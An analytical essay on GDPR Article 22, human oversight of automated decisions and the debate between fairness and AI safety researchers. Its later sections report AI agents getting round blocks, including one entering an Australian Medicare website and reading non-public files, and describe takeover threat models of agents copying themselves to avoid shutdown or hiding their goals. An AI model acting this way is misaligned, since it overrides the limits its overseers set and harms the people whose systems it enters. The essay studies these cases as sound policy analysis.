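European law guarantees less than individual justice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt explains in a review for Jotwell that European regulators read this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, safeguards such as human intervention are required.

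The word "solely" is hard to apply when a decision has several stages. Suppose an employer's software rejects 600 of 1,000 job applicants and a recruiter reviews the other 400. The 600 rejections are solely automated because nobody considered those applications, however carefully the recruiter reviewed the rest. The decisions about the other 400 are also solely automated if the recruiter just followed the software's ranking, but not if the recruiter really weighed each application.

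Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five complications of this kind. The table applies them to the employer.

| Complication | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|
| People may review only some of the cases | The 600 get no human judgment, although the process as a whole includes plenty |
| It is unclear where the decision occurs | It could be the software's cut or the recruiter's final choice |
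| "Significant" could refer to possible or actual effects | All 1,000 risked rejection by the software, but only 600 suffered it |
| Early automation can close off later outcomes | If the software removes everyone with a career break, the recruiter cannot choose any of them |
| Attention to the last step can hide earlier ones | An inspector who examines only the interviews would miss the software's cut |

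Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators can find clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic cases. The EU's Court of Justice gave a partial answer in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there could be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, since the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

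The SCHUFA ruling mainly affects which step counts as the decision. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on UK law, describes profiling as strictly the stage before a decision, but under the ruling the profile can itself be the decision. An outside company that scores the 1,000 applicants could therefore come under Article 22, even for some of the 400, if the recruiter nearly always follows its scores. It remains unclear how heavily a recruiter must rely on a score before the ruling applies.

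### Current rules in the UK and the EU

The UK has since loosened its version of the law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* confirms that the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Employers may now make such decisions more freely if they provide safeguards, though Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* notes that stricter rules still apply to especially sensitive data, such as health records. A UK employer could therefore let software reject the 600 if it told them about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. An employer in the EU would need one of the three exceptions.

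The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated. In one case study, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks closely at the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Rejected candidates may get none of the human attention that successful ones receive, which is the inequity Binns had warned about.

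The ICO also says that human involvement in designing a tool does not count, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular candidate. Huq argued that a model's designers build reasons into it in advance, and that these reasons can protect people against arbitrary treatment. Such reasons may justify a general rule, but the designers could not have considered the applicant with the dying parent.

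Article 14 of the EU's AI Act complements Article 22 of the GDPR by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), and override or stop them. This does not guarantee that anyone reviews a particular applicant's case. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties and rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead.

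### What the regulator expects of reviewers

Binns helped develop the ICO's approach during a research fellowship there. In *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 post for the regulator, Binns and Gallo wrote that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". Reviewers need the authority and competence to disagree with the system, and must weigh its recommendation along with other factors. Binns and Gallo added that complex AI systems also bring the risks of automation bias and of outputs that reviewers cannot interpret. The law firm Taylor Wessing reported in *ICO focuses on AI and biometric data* (2019) that the regulator also warned that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer has no additional data. This fits the argument for individual justice, since a reviewer who sees only the model's inputs has little chance of discovering what the model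 missed.

Later guidance, the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, distinguishes two uses of human review. To avoid the rules on solely automated decisions, an organisation must have a person meaningfully involved in every decision. If it accepts those rules, a person need only intervene case by case to protect someone's rights. According to the guidance, many challenges are likely to succeed, partly because some people's circumstances differ greatly from those in the training data. It also mentions cruder faults, such as a model putting everyone aged 20 to 39 in one category.

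If a recruiter spent ten minutes reviewing each application, 1,000 applications would take about 167 hours. The ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to give reviewers manageable caseloads, training and independence, but an employer that bought the software to save time has a strong reason not to follow this advice.

### Evidence that people oversee algorithms poorly

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, doubts that better working conditions would be enough. He examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Twenty restricted decisions that were solely automated, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

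Some of this evidence concerns people trusting algorithms too much. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. People also make mistakes when they disagree with an algorithm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often detained defendants whom a risk tool had recommended releasing, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence that staff using a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

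Two newer experiments support parts of this case. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. A recruiter reviewing the 400 might therefore repeat the software's bias while believing the choice was independent.

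Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial in which a US judge saw a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. This complicates Green's argument that human oversight requires people to check systems that predict better than they do, because the algorithm in this court did not predict better than the judge.

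Most of these studies measure accuracy or bias, which only partly capture individual justice. A reviewer could be bad at predicting who will reoffend and still recognise that a defendant missed a court date because her child was in hospital. A more worrying finding for Binns is that, in experiments, judges, law students and other participants gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. If a score has this effect, a reviewer who knows about the hospital visit may still give it less weight. One remedy Green considers promising is to have reviewers reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

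### Oversight of whole systems

Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it changes no decisions, but if it does change them, it raises the court's own concerns about accuracy and due process. Human oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

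Green therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any planned human review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

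Binns and Green agree on more than this criticism suggests. Green cites Binns to support the view that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis, though Green also accepts Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision. Both reject rubber-stamping, and Green's written justification resembles the account that Binns said a bank owes its customers. They place different weight on the individual reviewer. Green says that if an algorithm leaves out something relevant, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. But if Binns is right that nobody can list every relevant circumstance in advance, the agency will not always be able to add it. Where unforeseen circumstances often matter, Green's rule and Binns's premise together would favour not using the algorithm.

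Institutional oversight also needs evidence about how a system treats people as a group, and individual data rights can help to supply it. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with Uber drivers and trade union organisers in the UK. Drivers used their legal right to obtain their personal data from Uber, and the researchers combined the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips. They compared pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023, which uses an algorithm to vary fares and drivers' pay from trip to trip. Afterwards drivers earned less per hour and waited longer for jobs, their pay became less predictable and more unequal, and Uber's typical share of a fare rose from about 25% to 29%. A reviewer looking at one driver's fare could not have noticed this pattern. The comparison cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused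 all of these changes, because the drivers chose to take part and other changes in the market may have contributed.

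## The objection from AI safety researchers

Uber's pricing algorithm, a bank's credit model and an employer's screening software all do roughly what the companies set them up to do. People complain about the companies' aims, data or lack of explanation. AI safety researchers study a different kind of failure, in which a capable system does something its developers never intended and perhaps cannot stop. Some of them therefore think that work on fairness, however good, misses the most serious dangers.

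AI safety researchers direct their criticism at the fairness field as a whole. None appears to have criticised Binns by name, and Binns does not appear to have published a view on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

Binns's 2017 paper on public reason contains an early link to AI safety research. It warned against telling a system to maximise an outcome without suitable constraints, and added in a footnote that "significant challenges in specifying constraints remain". The footnote cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The entry in Binns's reference list still contains the search terms "Bostrom paperclip", so Binns probably had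 this example in mind.

Binns did not develop the point, but it bears on the paper's main argument. Bostrom worries that an organisation may state its system's goals and constraints carefully and still leave something out. Individual justice raises a similar problem, but an applicant can at least ask a human reviewer to consider the missing fact. With the paperclip machine, someone would have to notice the missing constraint in time and still be able to switch it off.

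### Why accountability might come too late

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave a prominent version of the safety case in *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024). They warn that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, rendering human intervention ineffective". They are concerned about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent with a harmful goal might win people's trust, acquire resources or copy itself onto other computers so that nobody could shut it down.

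In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) afterwards that some people fear a model that "pretends that it's pursuing the goal, but actually pursues a different goal", though he saw no sign of this in the July incident. Fortune also reported a milder case from May. OpenAI had told an internal model to post some test results to a company Slack channel, but the model got round its restrictions and posted them to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

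Cases like these fit badly with Binns's model of accountability. When the bank refuses a loan, it is clear what the decision was, whom it affected and who can reverse it. An agent may take thousands of steps that nobody at the company chose, and the harm may fall on people the company has never dealt with. If the agent conceals what it is doing, the company may give a sincere explanation that is false. The last stage of accountability, a sanction, can make a bank change its next decision, but it loses most of its value if the harm is irreversible, since a large enough catastrophe may prevent any later decisions.

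Part of this objection is unfair to Binns, who wanted organisations to examine their systems before something went wrong, not only afterwards. Binns also quoted a passage from Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford that a safety researcher could fully accept. If nobody can describe a system's successes and failures, they suggest, accountability might focus on whether it "should be built at all".

The objection is stronger on evidence. A bank can defend its credit model with records of past loans, because future borrowers will probably resemble past ones. A developer cannot defend a new agent this way if the agent behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, and a reasonable public should not accept good test results as proof of safety. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Without them, a developer could in good faith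 give the reasons Binns demands and still be badly wrong about whether its agent is safe.

Some safety researchers also argue from scale. Bostrom has written elsewhere that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving a million lives, because so many people could live in the future. If that is right, reducing the risk would take priority over correcting almost any amount of unfair lending. But by Binns's test, a government could not rest its policy on Bostrom's calculation alone, because reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give people who may never exist. It would not need the calculation, since nearly everyone can accept the aim of preventing the deaths of people alive today. The remaining disagreement would be mostly about how likely the catastrophe is, which public reason cannot settle.

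### The case for present harms

Many researchers on the fairness side think the focus on catastrophe gets the priorities backwards. In *No need to wait for the future* (2023), Wachter and Mittelstadt, both at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about advanced AI by arguing that the danger is already here. Later that year the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the government would not "rush to regulate" AI because it could not write sensible laws for a technology it did not yet understand. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Mittelstadt answered that this ignored years of research on AI's social and ethical risks. The complaint seems fair, because uncertainty about future systems was a poor reason to delay rules for credit scoring or recruitment software, which people understood quite well.

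A second complaint is that the AI industry benefits from warnings of catastrophe. The science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Ball (2026) adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Companies can gain from such warnings, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and a company that warns of distant dangers may look responsible while it resists rules on present ones. Still, a company's motive for a warning does not make it false. Ó hÉigeartaigh and many others who give similar warnings are academics, and their arguments need an answer regardless of what OpenAI gains from them.

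Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that if AI companies themselves call their technology an existential danger, the people whose money and use sustain it should ask for something better in return than a promise of growth. Binns has not endorsed this view, but it is close to his idea of accountability. The argument does not depend on whether the warnings are true, because growth looks like a poor return for a real danger, and companies that are exaggerating the danger owe the public an explanation.

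The most philosophical complaint is that calling a system "safe" doesn't specify for whom. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) that no group of experts should decide alone which harms matter and whose values a safe system should follow. For example, the system the US State Department uses to search foreign students' social media, discussed earlier, could work exactly as officials intend, with no deception or loss of control, and still be dangerous to a student who loses a visa because of a mistaken match. A safety researcher may reply that someone has to be able to control a system before anyone can argue about whom it should serve. That is true, but reliable control also makes a government better able to misuse the system.

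### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

The claim that attention to extreme risks distracts people from present harms is partly about psychology, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe.

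This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. Sunak's government could have neglected recruitment software even if every voter cared about it. To test the claim about institutions, researchers would need to compare what governments and funders did before and after extreme risks became prominent, and estimate what they would have done otherwise.

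Attention can also help both causes. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Bengio and colleagues wrote that discrimination by algorithms was already evident and that people did not have to choose between addressing current harms and future ones. A law requiring developers to test systems before release and report what went wrong could serve both purposes if the tests covered both kinds of harm.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, raise a different concern about the emphasis on extinction. People who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures in general, and researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded. If so, the emphasis could harm safety work, an effect the headline experiments did not measure.

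### Whether fairness and safety are separate fields

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also tested the assumption that safety research is mainly about extinction. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risk each addressed. The most common risk was noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain wrong labels. A lack of monitoring was also common. Undesirable behaviour, which includes research on whether an agent would let people correct it, was the rarest of the eight categories.

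They also mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts. The largest cluster concerned people and society, and included terms such as "trust" and "accountability". This suggests that a good deal of published safety research covers the same subject as Binns's work, and that much of the rest is ordinary engineering.

The method partly explains this result. The search looked for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that tolerate bad data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reduced this problem by excluding papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. But they acknowledge that they also left out most preprints and the online forums where researchers who worry about extinction often publish. A safety critic could even cite the ranking as support, since the kind of failure that most worries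 the critics was the one that peer-reviewed research had studied least.

Safety and ethics researchers study overlapping subjects but mostly write papers within their own communities. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community, and about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. This separation may help explain why safety researchers have criticised the fairness field without engaging with Binns's arguments in particular.

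### A breach of an Australian government website

An incident in June 2026 is a more concrete test of whether accountability helps when the system itself misbehaves. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, described it to reporters in New York on 24 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI's research team had used an internal model as an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent got round repeated blocks and entered a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote to the server. When Albanese spoke, investigators had found no evidence that it saw personal information.

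Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the website | At least 29 days |
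| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 9 days |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 5 days |

The first 54 days were a failure of control. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the breach, which Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called "unintended" in AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Nobody noticed it at the time. The Australian government did not detect it itself, and OpenAI found it only by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who said that if such a well-resourced laboratory could not see its own agent in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

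No explanation to the people affected could have stopped the agent on 19 June, but an explanation in advance might have done more. According to Information Age, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. People at OpenAI had therefore decided to give such an agent internet access, and they could have been asked why this was necessary and how they would know if the agent got past a block. An honest answer to the second question would have been that they might not know for weeks. Australians could not have asked these questions, because they did not know about the research. Only a regulator or an outside auditor with access to OpenAI's internal work could have asked them.

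The failure to account for the breach began once OpenAI knew about it. At least 29 days passed before the company told anyone in the Australian government, and it then wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. By Binns's standard, the email was barely an account, since the people who received it could not yet judge what had happened. Preventing this second failure required no new science, because someone at OpenAI could have telephoned in August, though the government was partly responsible for the nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and admitted that it should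 have handled its response better.

The late account was still useful. OpenAI told the government about the weakness the agent had found, and officials closed the website and moved its data to more secure systems. The weakness had remained open for the 83 days between the breach and the email, and a criminal could have found it too. Earlier disclosure would have shortened that period, though it would not have undone the breach.

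Binns's account needs some changes to fit this case. The case involved no decision about a particular person, so nobody was in the position of the bank's customer. When a journalist asked how many people the breach had affected, Albanese said there was no evidence that it had affected any individual. OpenAI owed its explanation to the agency and, through the government, to the public. That is closer to Pamuk's public justification than to the bank's letter to a customer. Sanctions remained possible, and Albanese said the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

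The incident only partly supports each side. It supports the safety researchers' claim that an agent can go well beyond its task without anyone wanting it to. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent hid its purpose, so the incident is not evidence of the deception that Ó hÉigeartaigh described. The damage was also small and mostly reversible. The fairness side can point out that people at a company chose to run the agent and later chose when to tell those affected.

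### Rules on reporting incidents

OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, had already told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not cover the kinds of incidents OpenAI had been disclosing. A company that reports voluntarily also chooses what to report and when, so its own standards prevail, as Binns worried the bank's would.

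In November Albanese promised "mandatory" safeguards, including a duty to report breaches, independent checks of the most advanced models and a new regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, but the review recommended only that officials consider reporting deadlines. The review set no reporting rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

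A reporting duty would address the 29 days better than the 54, because a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI could explain the Medicare breach because it had records of what the agent did and staff who could interpret them. Such explanations may become harder to give. Fortune also reported that in OpenAI's evaluations of its newer model Astra, the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. If developers lose that evidence and find no substitute, a company could be willing to explain what its agent did but unable to.
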